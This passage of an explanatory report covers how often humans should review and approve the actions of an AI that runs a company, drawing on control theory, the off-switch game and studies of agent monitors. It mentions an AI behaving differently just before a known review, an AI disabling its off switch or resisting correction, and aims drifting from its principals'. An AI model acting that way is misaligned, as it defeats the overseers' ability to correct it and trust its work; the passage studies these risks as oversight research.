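A fault's daily cost can also grow, for example if the AI copies a wrong pricing rule into more and more products. If the cost starts at $1,000 a day and doubles every day, the best interval falls modestly, from 3.5 days to about two, but choosing the wrong interval becomes much more expensive. Weekly reviews now cost about $3,700 a day, compared with $436 when the fault's daily cost stays level.

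### How much correction a growing error needs

Control theory is the study of how to keep a system, such as an aircraft, near a desired state by measuring and correcting it. It includes an exact result about errors that grow on their own.

Imagine a controller that knows only that an error lies somewhere in a range of width W. If the error doubles every day, the range will be 2W wide tomorrow. A message of one bit, such as "too high" or "too low", cuts the range in half, so one bit a day returns it to W but never makes it smaller. At one bit every two days, the range is 32 times as wide after ten days. Any new disturbance adds to it, so the controller needs more than one bit a day. In general, an error that grows by a factor of a at each step needs

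R > log₂ a

bits per step. If a system has several errors that grow independently, it needs the sum of their logarithms. Errors that shrink by themselves need no bits.

This is the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions, and Nair and Evans proved one for systems with ongoing random disturbances. When engineers don't know exactly how fast the errors grow, the limit also depends on the size of that uncertainty, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014).

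By the earlier estimate, an overseer's yes or no carries about 0.28 bits about what the principals want. If an AI's misunderstanding of its principals were an error of this kind and doubled daily, holding it back would take at least four answers a day. All 36 daily answers carry about 10 bits, enough to hold back roughly ten such errors if every answer were relevant to them.

Part of the analogy holds. If misunderstandings build on each other, corrections have to arrive fast enough to keep up, however cleverly each one is used. Unreliable answers are a further risk. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that when a growing error is corrected over a channel that could garble any message, very large deviations stay much more likely than under a bell curve. This is because a long enough run of garbled messages lets a "backlog" of uncertainty build up. For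 the company, such a run could be a week in which all three overseers are tired.

The rest of the analogy is weak. No one has shown that an AI's errors about goals double in a day, or that they grow at all. The theorem assumes a sensor that measures the error and sends the most useful bit about it, whereas overseers respond to whatever the AI proposes. It also assumes that the system follows the correction. Even in engineering, the simple formula is for linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes. In nonlinear systems, keeping the system near one point is a different problem from returning it there from any starting state.

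The theorem doesn't set a review interval either, because it concerns average rates. An eight-bit message once a week averages more than one bit a day, but the range still grows 128-fold before each message arrives.

### Placing checks within a task

When a task has a known number of steps, overseers can also choose after which steps to check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, such as booking a trip or editing an image. Most followed the same cycle. They *confirmed* whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the history from the beginning to *diagnose* where the first error was, told the agent how to *correct* it, and waited while the agent *redid* everything from that step on. People looked for an error in 35 of the 40 trials and corrected one in 33.

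Checking only at the end annoyed seven of the eight, but one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". To find the best compromise, Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time for each possible schedule. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. If confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing take the same time at every step, the expected time to finish is

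T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) t_redo + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and V(i) is the lowest T(i, j) that any choice of j can give. The user always spends time confirming. If there's no error, the remaining time is V(j). If the first error is at step m, the user inspects the steps up to m, explains the mistake and waits for the agent to redo steps m to j. Only the steps before m now count as verified, so the remaining time is V(m − 1).

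The solution starts at the end of the task and works backward. In the paper's example, an agent takes five steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The calculation leaves out correction time because every error needs correcting under any schedule. With only the last step left, the expected remaining time is V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives about 1.5 units. Continuing back to the start puts the checks after steps 2 and 5, for an expected total of 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The first check comes early because the first two steps are the most likely to fail. The paper's own walkthrough adds a check after step 3, which doesn't follow from the equation as printed.

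Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with checks on the calculated schedule and once with a single check at the end. The calculated schedule cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, which is the 13.54 percent saving Changkun cites, and 81 percent of people preferred it. Nobody tried approving every step, so the trial only shows that people preferred the schedule to a single check at the end.

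The extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Each confirmation also took 38 percent less time, because people had to think about only the most recent steps.

This method suits work that people can clearly mark right or wrong, and even simple errands can't always be marked this way. One agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants had trouble deciding whether that was an error. Judgements about objectives are often similarly hard to mark right or wrong.

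The method also minimizes time without accounting for how much harm an error could do. For a 16-step task in which each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the method's best schedule is one check at the end. By then there is a 15 percent chance that at least one step has gone wrong, which is acceptable for a shopping cart but not for a supplier contract. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

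### Reviewing early in a long project

A similar question arises in large projects, except that the overseer may be limited to a fixed number of reviews. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an agent that builds something in T stages while a person reviews the work K times. The person knows what each stage should achieve, but the agent has to guess.

They assume that the agent's expected error grows with the number of stages since the last review, and in the same way after every review. Each review leaves a fixed fraction κ of the error in the stages it covers. Reviews take more work later in the project because the person has more to read.

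Under these assumptions, Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the project goes on. To see why, suppose a gap of four stages comes before a gap of two. Swapping them leaves the total error unchanged, since the project still has one gap of each length. But the review between them now comes two stages earlier, when there is less to read, so the new schedule takes less review work.

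This proof depends on the assumption that reviewers have more to read at each review as the project grows. Luo and Ding show that without this assumption, the gaps between reviews should be almost equal. They also suggest that early feedback helps by narrowing the agent's search, which is plausible but isn't part of their assumptions. For the example company, the theorem therefore applies to a growing project such as a new warehouse, but not to daily operations, where each review covers only what has happened since the last one.

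To find a schedule, Luo and Ding let the hidden target wander by the same typical amount at each stage, so that the expected squared error grows by one unit per stage. Over a gap of d stages, the errors add up to 1 + 2 + … + d, or d(d + 1)/2. The total to minimize is

Σ [κd_j(d_j + 1)/2 + η(K − j)d_j] + d_K(d_K + 1)/2

where the sum runs over j from 0 to K − 1. The gaps before the reviews are d_0 to d_{K−1}, and d_K is the number of stages after the last one. The number η measures the cost of reading one more stage against the error that one stage adds. It is multiplied by K − j because lengthening an early gap delays every review after it.

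The algorithm starts with one stage before each review and gives each remaining stage to the gap where it adds least to the total. With ten stages, three reviews, κ = 0.5 and η = 0.9, seven stages remain, and the table shows what each would add in each position.

| Stage to place | Before review 1 | Before review 2 | Before review 3 | After review 3 | Cheapest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
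| First | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | After review 3 |
| Second | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Before review 3 |
| Third | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | After review 3 |
| Fourth | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | Before review 3 |
| Fifth | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | Before review 2 |
| Sixth | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | Before review 3 |
| Seventh | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | After review 3 |

The gaps are 1, 2 and 4 stages, with 3 left after the last review, so the person reviews after stages 1, 3 and 7. If reading takes less effort and η is 0.3, the reviews move to stages 2, 5 and 8, which are nearly evenly spaced. If η is above 6, all three reviews come at the start and nobody reviews the last seven stages. Luo and Ding recommend keeping one review for the finished product, which would prevent this.

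Two experiments tested six schedules, with language models as agent, overseer and judge. In the first, the agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, and the overseer compared its drafts with the real sections. In the second, the agent built ten web pages from a short prompt, while the overseer had a more detailed design document. The judge gave marks from 1 to 10. The table shows the average marks and their standard errors, which measure how far an average might be off by chance.

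| Reviews after stages | Related-work sections | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Reviews clearly helped. For related-work sections, their timing made no visible difference to quality, and all five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of each other. But the late reviews made the overseer read three and a half times as much text as the earliest ones. For web pages, bunching the reviews at either end did worse than spreading them out. The best schedule beat the nearly even one by less than a standard error, though, and the schedule with the fastest-growing gaps did worse than both. So the experiments support spreading reviews out and not leaving them all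 until late, but offer little evidence that growing gaps produce better work than even ones.

Studies of where agents go wrong provide better evidence for early reviews. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs. The median fault entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared much later. Restoring the agent's own state to what it was before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the runs. More often the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Because all of these runs failed, they can't show how often an early review would interrupt work that was going well.

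Luo and Ding's mathematics doesn't cover an AI whose aims drift. Their agent always produces its best estimate of what the person wants, so it makes mistakes only because it doesn't know the target, and each review returns its error to the same starting point. If an AI's aims were drifting away from its principals', its errors might depend on how long it had been running rather than on the time since the last review. Feedback might improve its drafts without changing its aims. Lengthening the gaps between reviews would then be a mistake, because the longest unreviewed stretch would come when the aims had drifted furthest.

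### Adjusting the interval to what reviews find

A fixed schedule sets the same time between reviews whether the work is going well or badly. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, measured how this affects results on 300 real bug reports from open-source software. A second language model inspected a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it advice. The agent had fixed 145 of the bugs without monitoring, and it still fixed at least 88 percent of these at every interval. Of the 155 bugs it had failed to fix alone, it fixed 24 percent with inspections every 3 steps and 14 percent with inspections every 15. No single interval suited both groups, and nobody knows at the start of a task which group it belongs to.

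Cadence, a system for monitoring AI agents, first inspects the agent's work after 5 steps. If the agent seems to be on track or has made only a minor slip, the monitor gives advice and waits 2 steps longer before the next inspection, up to a maximum of 20. If it finds a serious problem, it discards the agent's next step, makes the agent try again, and returns to an interval of 5. One of the two agents tested fixed 42.3 percent of the bugs with Cadence, compared with 34 percent with ordinary advice every 5 steps and 17 percent alone.

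Most of Cadence's advantage over ordinary advice came from the monitor's power to discard a step rather than its flexible timing. When the monitor had that power but inspected every 5 steps, the agent fixed 42.0 percent, almost exactly as many as with Cadence, but the monitor made 8.0 inspections per task instead of 5.9. With inspections every 3 steps, the agent fixed 45.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the monitor made more than twice as many inspections as with Cadence.

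Saving a quarter of the inspections is a modest benefit when a model does the inspecting and a larger one for three people with 65 minutes a day. They could wait half a day longer after each clean review and return to a short interval after a serious finding. But a review can be clean because the work was good or because the reviewer missed something, and this rule lengthens the interval in both cases. The maximum interval therefore matters more for people than it did for Cadence, which rarely reached its maximum.

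### How soon a review goes out of date

Reviews also inform decisions about how much the AI may do alone, and that information becomes less useful as the AI and its surroundings change. Zhang and Esposito estimated how fast this happens for an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its real interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026.

The agent's quality changed even when the firm's records showed no update, typically by 0.086 standard deviations a week on the quality index. If weekly changes are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of time, reaching about 0.19 (√5 × 0.086) after five weeks. Combined with the uncertainty left over from the last batch, this comes to 0.20, the largest change measured around any of the firm's own updates. So after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer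 tell whether a change that large had happened.

Five weeks is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate the rate of change precisely. Most of the unexplained movement was also a single jump in late May, which a smooth forecast describes poorly. Someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the underlying model's supplier may have altered it without notice, or the mix of job applicants may have changed. Whatever the cause, a firm that reviewed its AI only after its own updates would have missed the jump.

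Reviews are harder to compare when different people do the scoring. Two people who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, about four times the change that the company was trying to detect. If its three overseers take turns, a strict one who follows a lenient one can make a stable AI look as if it has got worse. At least one overseer should be the same in every review.

The index covered factors such as delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. It didn't measure the agent's aims, and nobody has a comparable estimate for those. The five weeks also shouldn't replace the 3.5 days in the inspection formula. The five weeks concern how long an overall judgement of the AI stays current, whereas a short inspection interval limits the damage from individual faults.

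### The example company's review schedule

A three-hour review every 3.5 days takes about 51 minutes a day, which fits into the 65 minutes a day the overseers have left. The shortest interval that fits is 180/65, or about 2.8 days. Within that limit, the choice of interval depends on how many faults a review finds.

Suppose the overseers spend their three hours judging actions at random. At ten minutes each they get through 18, out of about 27,000 that the AI has taken without approval in 2.8 days. If a fault affects one action in a hundred, the sample includes an affected action with probability 1 − 0.99^18, or 17 percent. Even if the overseers always recognize a fault when they see one, the average fault survives for 15 days. The table applies the earlier formula to this and to two better kinds of review. (All of these numbers are invented.)

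| Share of faults a review finds | Best interval | Daily cost at that interval | Daily cost at 2.8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 days | $346 | $355 |
| 50% | 2.0 days | $600 | $632 |
| 17% | 1.0 days | $1,153 | $1,752 |

With random sampling, the overseers should review every day, which would take three hours they don't have. But if they can find half the faults in the same three hours, they save more than $1,100 a day without reviewing more often. They could start with whatever has changed since the last review, such as a new supplier or a sudden fall in refunds, and look at individual actions only where something seems odd.

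The principals might also prefer that the AI not know exactly when the next review will come, in case it works differently just before one. They can divide the calendar into periods of 2.8 days and review at a random moment in each. On average, a fault then lasts only about a sixth longer before the next review than it would with evenly spaced reviews. They should add a review whenever the developer updates the AI, since the old findings may no longer apply. For a project such as the new warehouse, they can schedule the first review right after the first stage, when the AI has made its main assumptions but hasn't yet signed a lease.

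## Letting the AI ask less often as it learns what its overseers would say

The approval rules and the review schedule take up nearly all of the overseers' six hours a day, and would do so no matter how well the AI knew its principals. But after the principals have refused ten proposals to raise prices without notice, the AI should be able to predict their answer to the eleventh. If it acted on such predictions, the overseers could keep their time for questions whose answers it can't predict. But the AI may be wrong about which questions those are.

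### Asking at random and predicting the rest

Christiano's "human in the counterfactual loop", described on Arbital, takes this idea nearly to its limit. Each time the AI would need an answer, the system flips a coin that comes up heads with a tiny probability, say 0.001 percent. Only if it comes up heads does a human receive the context and give an answer, possibly long after the AI has acted. In either case, the AI predicts what the human would say if the coin had come up heads, and acts as if it had already received that answer.

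At this rate, the example company's AI would ask one question every ten days. Its three overseers work a combined 60 hours in that time and could in principle spend all of them on that question. The AI would then be predicting what people conclude after days of thought instead of ten minutes, which is part of the attraction of asking less often. Alternatively, the overseers could keep making 36 judgements a day and cover 360 companies of the same size. Christiano imagines one person overseeing a warehouse of thousands of machines and carefully reviewing only a few decisions each day or month.

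The overseers' actual answer gives the AI something definite to predict and shows the overseers how good its predictions are. It comes too late to stop the action it concerns, so it does not serve as approval.

Christiano gives two reasons for an AI to keep asking some questions. First, people have to stay in practice, since someone consulted once a century may have forgotten what the job is. He considers this a weak requirement because it applies to the person, not to each machine. Second, the AI needs data. A sophisticated AI could get much of it indirectly, just as someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can tell that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weaker AI may need regular answers, although many similar systems can share them.

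The random choice of questions matters. Developers usually train a model on one set of cases and then use it on others, which may differ in ways nobody noticed. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, explains how random questions avoid this problem. Any decision can become a training case, and the coin flip that determines whether it does happens only after the AI has decided. If the AI can't predict the coin flip, the cases people judge can't differ noticeably from the cases they don't, so good answers on the judged cases are evidence of good answers on the rest.

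But that evidence builds up slowly, and it measures only the AI's average accuracy. Suppose the AI correctly predicts the overseers' answers to all 36 questions in a year. The overseers can then be 95 percent confident only that it is wrong less than 8 percent of the time, which could still mean almost 800 actions a day. Only five in every 10,000 actions are irreversible, so the coin would select one about every 55 years. The company would need a coin that comes up heads far more often for consequential actions.

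### When an AI can safely stop asking

Christiano assumes good predictions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that starts with no knowledge and must decide when to ask.

At each step, their agent meets a new situation and either acts or queries a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the chance of getting through safely. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own:

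regret = (chance that the mentor avoids catastrophe) − (chance that the agent does)

If the company's overseers would have a 99 percent chance of getting through a year safely and the AI would have a 90 percent chance, the AI's regret is 9 percentage points.

The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can transfer answers between similar situations. If it copies what the mentor did in a situation a distance d away, the added risk is at most L × d, for some fixed number L.

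Even with this assumption, asking less and less can provably be disastrous. For any algorithm whose query rate falls to zero as the number of steps grows, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some settings the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof represents situations as points on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, independently of the other sections, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the rest. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess does little harm because the sections are short, but the harm adds up.

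For example, with L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, at least nine-tenths of the sections never get a query. The agent therefore guesses on about 900,000 steps and gets about 450,000 of them wrong. A wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000. The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries and well below the number of steps. With a million sections, each mistake would add so little risk that even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with a probability of at least 61 percent.

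The proof rules out a query rate that falls to zero, but it doesn't show how high the rate must stay. It also relies on a mentor whose decisions, unlike most people's, have no pattern.

Plaut and colleagues' second result covers mentors whose policy is *learnable*, which roughly means that a learner told the right answer after every guess would soon make very few mistakes. Suppose the overseers approve every payment below a fixed limit, which is a whole number of dollars under a million. A learner that always guesses from the middle of the remaining range will find the limit after at most 20 mistakes. The patternless mentor is not learnable, because each section adds a fact that the learner can't work out from the other sections.

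For learnable mentors, there is an algorithm whose regret and query rate both fall toward zero. It keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following and gives each one a weight. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong answer. Otherwise it picks a policy, favoring those with high weights, and follows it. But if the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the mentor chose the action that policy recommends, it asks the mentor first.

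The proof separately bounds the number of mistakes and the harm from each one. Lowering the weights keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits their harm because the agent acts alone only when it is close to a case the mentor has already answered. The longer the agent is expected to run, the stricter its standard of familiarity, and the total harm from its mistakes shrinks toward zero. The stricter standard doesn't produce too many questions because, roughly, only a limited number of situations can all be far apart from one another.

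An agent in this model only has to avoid catastrophe. The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), also requires it to earn high rewards. The agent's actions now affect which situations it meets later, and nobody can reset it after a mistake. The paper gives the example of a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven" forever and the other to "Hell". The agent can't safely learn which is which by trying them, so it has to ask.

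Regret now measures how much less total reward the agent earns than a mentor who starts from the same place and acts separately. If an AI signs a ruinous lease in January, the damage therefore counts toward its regret even if it manages the resulting bankruptcy perfectly from February. The proof splits regret into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in those situations. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both small. The average loss per step and the query rate again fall toward zero.

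They may fall very slowly, however. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed query rate after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The example company's AI takes 3.65 million actions a year. Ignoring the constants in the formula, it would ask about 2.3 percent of those actions in the first year if one number described every situation, but 50 percent if it took ten. The overseers can answer questions about only 0.36 percent of them. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rate barely falls when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that a stock of past decisions could help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking. A model trained on human writing starts with something like this stock, but nobody has proved how much that reduces the number of questions.

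### Why an AI would ask at all

Plaut's agents ask because their algorithm requires it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers whether an AI that chose for itself would also ask. The paper's AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human, who either allows it or switches the AI off. The AI's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

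Suppose the example company's AI can sign a contract that will earn the principals $10,000 if it suits them and cost them $15,000 if it doesn't. (All figures are invented.) If the AI is 80 percent confident that the contract suits them, signing is worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 15,000 = $5,000 on average. An overseer who always judged correctly would approve only contracts that suit the principals, so asking would be worth 0.8 × 10,000 = $8,000 on average. The table also includes an overseer who judges correctly eight times out of ten.

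| AI's confidence that the contract is good | Sign without asking | Ask a perfect overseer | Ask an overseer who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5,000 | $8,000 | $5,800 |
| 95% | $8,750 | $9,500 | $7,450 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never does worse by asking a perfectly rational human than by acting alone, and that it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. If the human is fallible, asking helps only when the AI is unsure enough. When the AI is 95 percent confident, asking the overseer in the last column loses $1,300.

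That loss comes entirely from good contracts that the overseer wrongly refuses. If an overseer approved every good contract and refused only 13.6 percent of bad ones (the catch rate in the Anthropic experiment), asking at 95 percent confidence would still gain $102. Careless approval wastes the overseer's time, but unlike frequent wrong refusals, it gives this AI little reason to stop asking.

If the AI's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking has a general formula:

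gain = σ² × s − |μ| × P(overruled)

Here s measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(overruled) is the chance that the human rejects the AI's best guess. The gain is larger when the AI is uncertain and the human is discerning. A confident AI loses more each time someone overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

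Making the AI as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because an AI that is less confident than its evidence warrants picks worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that an AI that infers a fallible person's preferences from what the person communicates will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain.

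This is a problem if the AI is meant to ask less as it learns, because the learning that makes questions unnecessary also removes its reason to defer. Christiano's proposal is safer here because his AI predicts what the overseer would *say*, while the AI in the off-switch game estimates what would be *good* for the overseer. If both were 95 percent confident that the contract was good for the overseer but expected a refusal, Christiano's AI would drop it and the other would sign. The principals should therefore want the AI to stop asking because it can predict their answer, never because it thinks their answer would be wrong.

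### When both sides decide how much oversight to use

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends it to a long series of decisions in which the human must also choose where to pay attention. At each step, the AI chooses to *play* (act alone) or *ask*, and at the same time the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
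|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The AI's action goes ahead | The AI's action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The AI's action goes ahead | The human can keep it, replace it or shut the AI down |

The human can't override an AI that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent work that moves too fast for anyone to intervene by force, so safety depends on whether the AI asks.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which the AI's preference for acting alone is good news for the human. They assume a *potential game*, in which the two players' values share a common part:

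AI's value = Φ + (a part that depends only on the human's policy)

human's value = Φ + (a part that depends only on the AI's policy)

Suppose the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in one situation. The human's policy hasn't changed, so the whole gain must come from Φ. The human shares this gain but could still lose overall if the second part of their own value falls. To rule this out, Overman and Bayati add the *ask-burden condition*, under which the second part never falls when the AI stops asking, so the human can't be worse off.

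The condition means that people get no separate benefit from being asked, but they often do. One benefit, as Christiano points out, is staying in practice. The example company's principals may also learn how their business works mainly from the AI's questions. If the AI stopped asking, they could save time at first but later be unable to judge its proposals.

The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem then holds by definition, so it can't help principals who are unsure whether the AI shares their aims. They can make more use of a weaker version, which says that if the AI's and the human's values never differ by more than δ, and the AI gains more than 2δ by acting alone, the human gains too. If the values could differ by up to $1,000 in the company's case, the AI's preference for acting alone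 would be reassuring only when it stood to gain more than $2,000.

In the second theorem, both players receive the same penalties for an unsafe action, for asking and for overseeing. If some pair of policies avoids unsafe actions completely, one such pair does so with the least oversight, and with that pair neither player can reduce its effort on its own without risking an unsafe action. The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will find this pair, so Overman and Bayati tested whether players could learn it.

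In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a goal in a simple grid world, and lava was then put in its path. The overseer didn't know the route and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent and overseer learned to avoid the lava entirely, and by the end the agent asked the overseer on 28 percent of its moves.

The more realistic test used 144 office and household tasks in which an AI assistant had vague instructions. In one, it had to give guests access to a smart lock without knowing for certain who was invited or how long their access should last. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the AI and the human. After training on 114 tasks, they worked on the other 30. Averaged over ten training runs, the AI asked in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8 percent of risky situations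 and 2.7 percent of safe ones.

These figures are impressive, but the simulated human never got tired and learned from the same rewards as the AI. The experimenters had also labeled in advance which situations were risky and how much harm each could do, which nobody does in a real company.

Even the same rates would overwhelm the example company. If the AI asked about 3.9 percent of the 9,800 minor actions it takes each day, overseers would get 382 questions a day, on top of 199 about consequential actions. The AI would also take about 11 irreversible actions without asking in a typical year. It would have to ask about a far smaller share of minor actions than the models in the test did, and the harness would still have to stop the irreversible actions it didn't ask about.

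### What selective questions cost today

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review current agents need to reach a set level of reliability. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. They then looked for the rule that reached the set reliability with the fewest verdicts sent to a clinician, fixed that rule, and tested it on cases they had held back.

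GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time on its own, and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5 percent of the time. But for agent and clinician together to qualify as 76 percent reliable, a clinician had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which of its verdicts were wrong. A principal who chose between them by accuracy alone would pick the one that needs more supervision.

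If the same percentages applied to the example company's 200 consequential actions a day, its overseers would have to judge 78 of them with one AI and 59 with the other. At 12 judgements each, the company would need seven overseers for the first AI or five for the second. Reliability would be only 76 percent, far too low for decisions about contracts. Medical records may be harder to judge than orders for stock, and the percentages depend on how accurate the reviewing clinicians are assumed to be. Still, today's agents seem to need human help much more often than once every ten days.

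### Testing the assumptions

All of these approaches need somebody competent to ask, because low regret means only that the AI does about as well as its mentor. If the example company's overseers had a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding disaster on each of its 1,825 irreversible actions a year, they would have only a 16 percent chance of getting through the year safely, and so would an AI with no regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this limit. They think dangerous uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid a use if no such person exists.

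Christiano has the best reply, which is that the AI can predict what its overseers would decide after long thought, and this prediction can be a better guide than the same people's hurried judgment. He suggests testing this by recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people deliberate on them at length, and checking whether the AI or a person working at normal speed better predicts their conclusions. If the AI predicts them better, the case against letting it decide becomes much weaker.

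Long thought doesn't help people who lack the relevant facts, though. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that even a perfectly rational human is sometimes the wrong person to ask. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

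| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So an AI with exactly the right aims would sometimes act without asking, even when the human is rational.

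The problem disappears if the AI can say which code it has. The human then runs it only when it fits the system, for an average of 2, which beats both other policies. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to a rational human. But they also show that partial communication can make the best policy less deferential. The overseers' competence to answer therefore depends on what the AI tells them as well as on how long they think.

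The AI also has to recognize when a situation is new. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. They look almost identical, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a system that compared only their sizes would wrongly treat the second as familiar. In the example company, a $400 refund may look like hundreds of earlier ones, even though this customer is suing the company. The proofs assume that the AI detects such differences perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem.

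Agents that fail have often missed evidence that was available to them. In 72 percent of the 95 failed runs in the study by Wang and colleagues, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of all the runs, but no response corrected the error.

Random questions help with part of this problem, because the coin is as likely to select a case that only looks familiar as any other. They work well for mistakes that recur, such as a whole class of bad refunds, but a rare disaster will probably happen before the coin selects anything like it. For rare disasters, the company could have a second model read the AI's evidence. Wang and colleagues include independent judges like this among the controls that could have reached most of the failures they studied.

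The last assumption is that the AI has a motive to ask. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the off-switch result holds only if the AI's uncertainty about its goal is well calibrated and the human's interventions are reasonably informative. The same paper cites researcher Ryan Carey's objection that an AI with mistaken beliefs about the human's rationality or values can resist correction even in a framework built to prevent such resistance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that if the AI can learn what the human wants from other sources, it may disable the off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide alone. A company's AI has many such sources, including its principals' emails.

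The principals can reduce their dependence on the AI's motives by having the harness choose at random when to ask an overseer and hold irreversible actions for approval. The AI then can't choose which of these questions reach an overseer. The principals can also look for an AI whose training gives it the right motive. This is the hope behind Christiano's approval-directed agents, which aim to do what their overseers would rate highly. Neither approach is complete, since a harness can hold only the actions somebody has programmed it to detect, and nobody can yet verify an AI's motives directly.

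### Lowering the company's query rate

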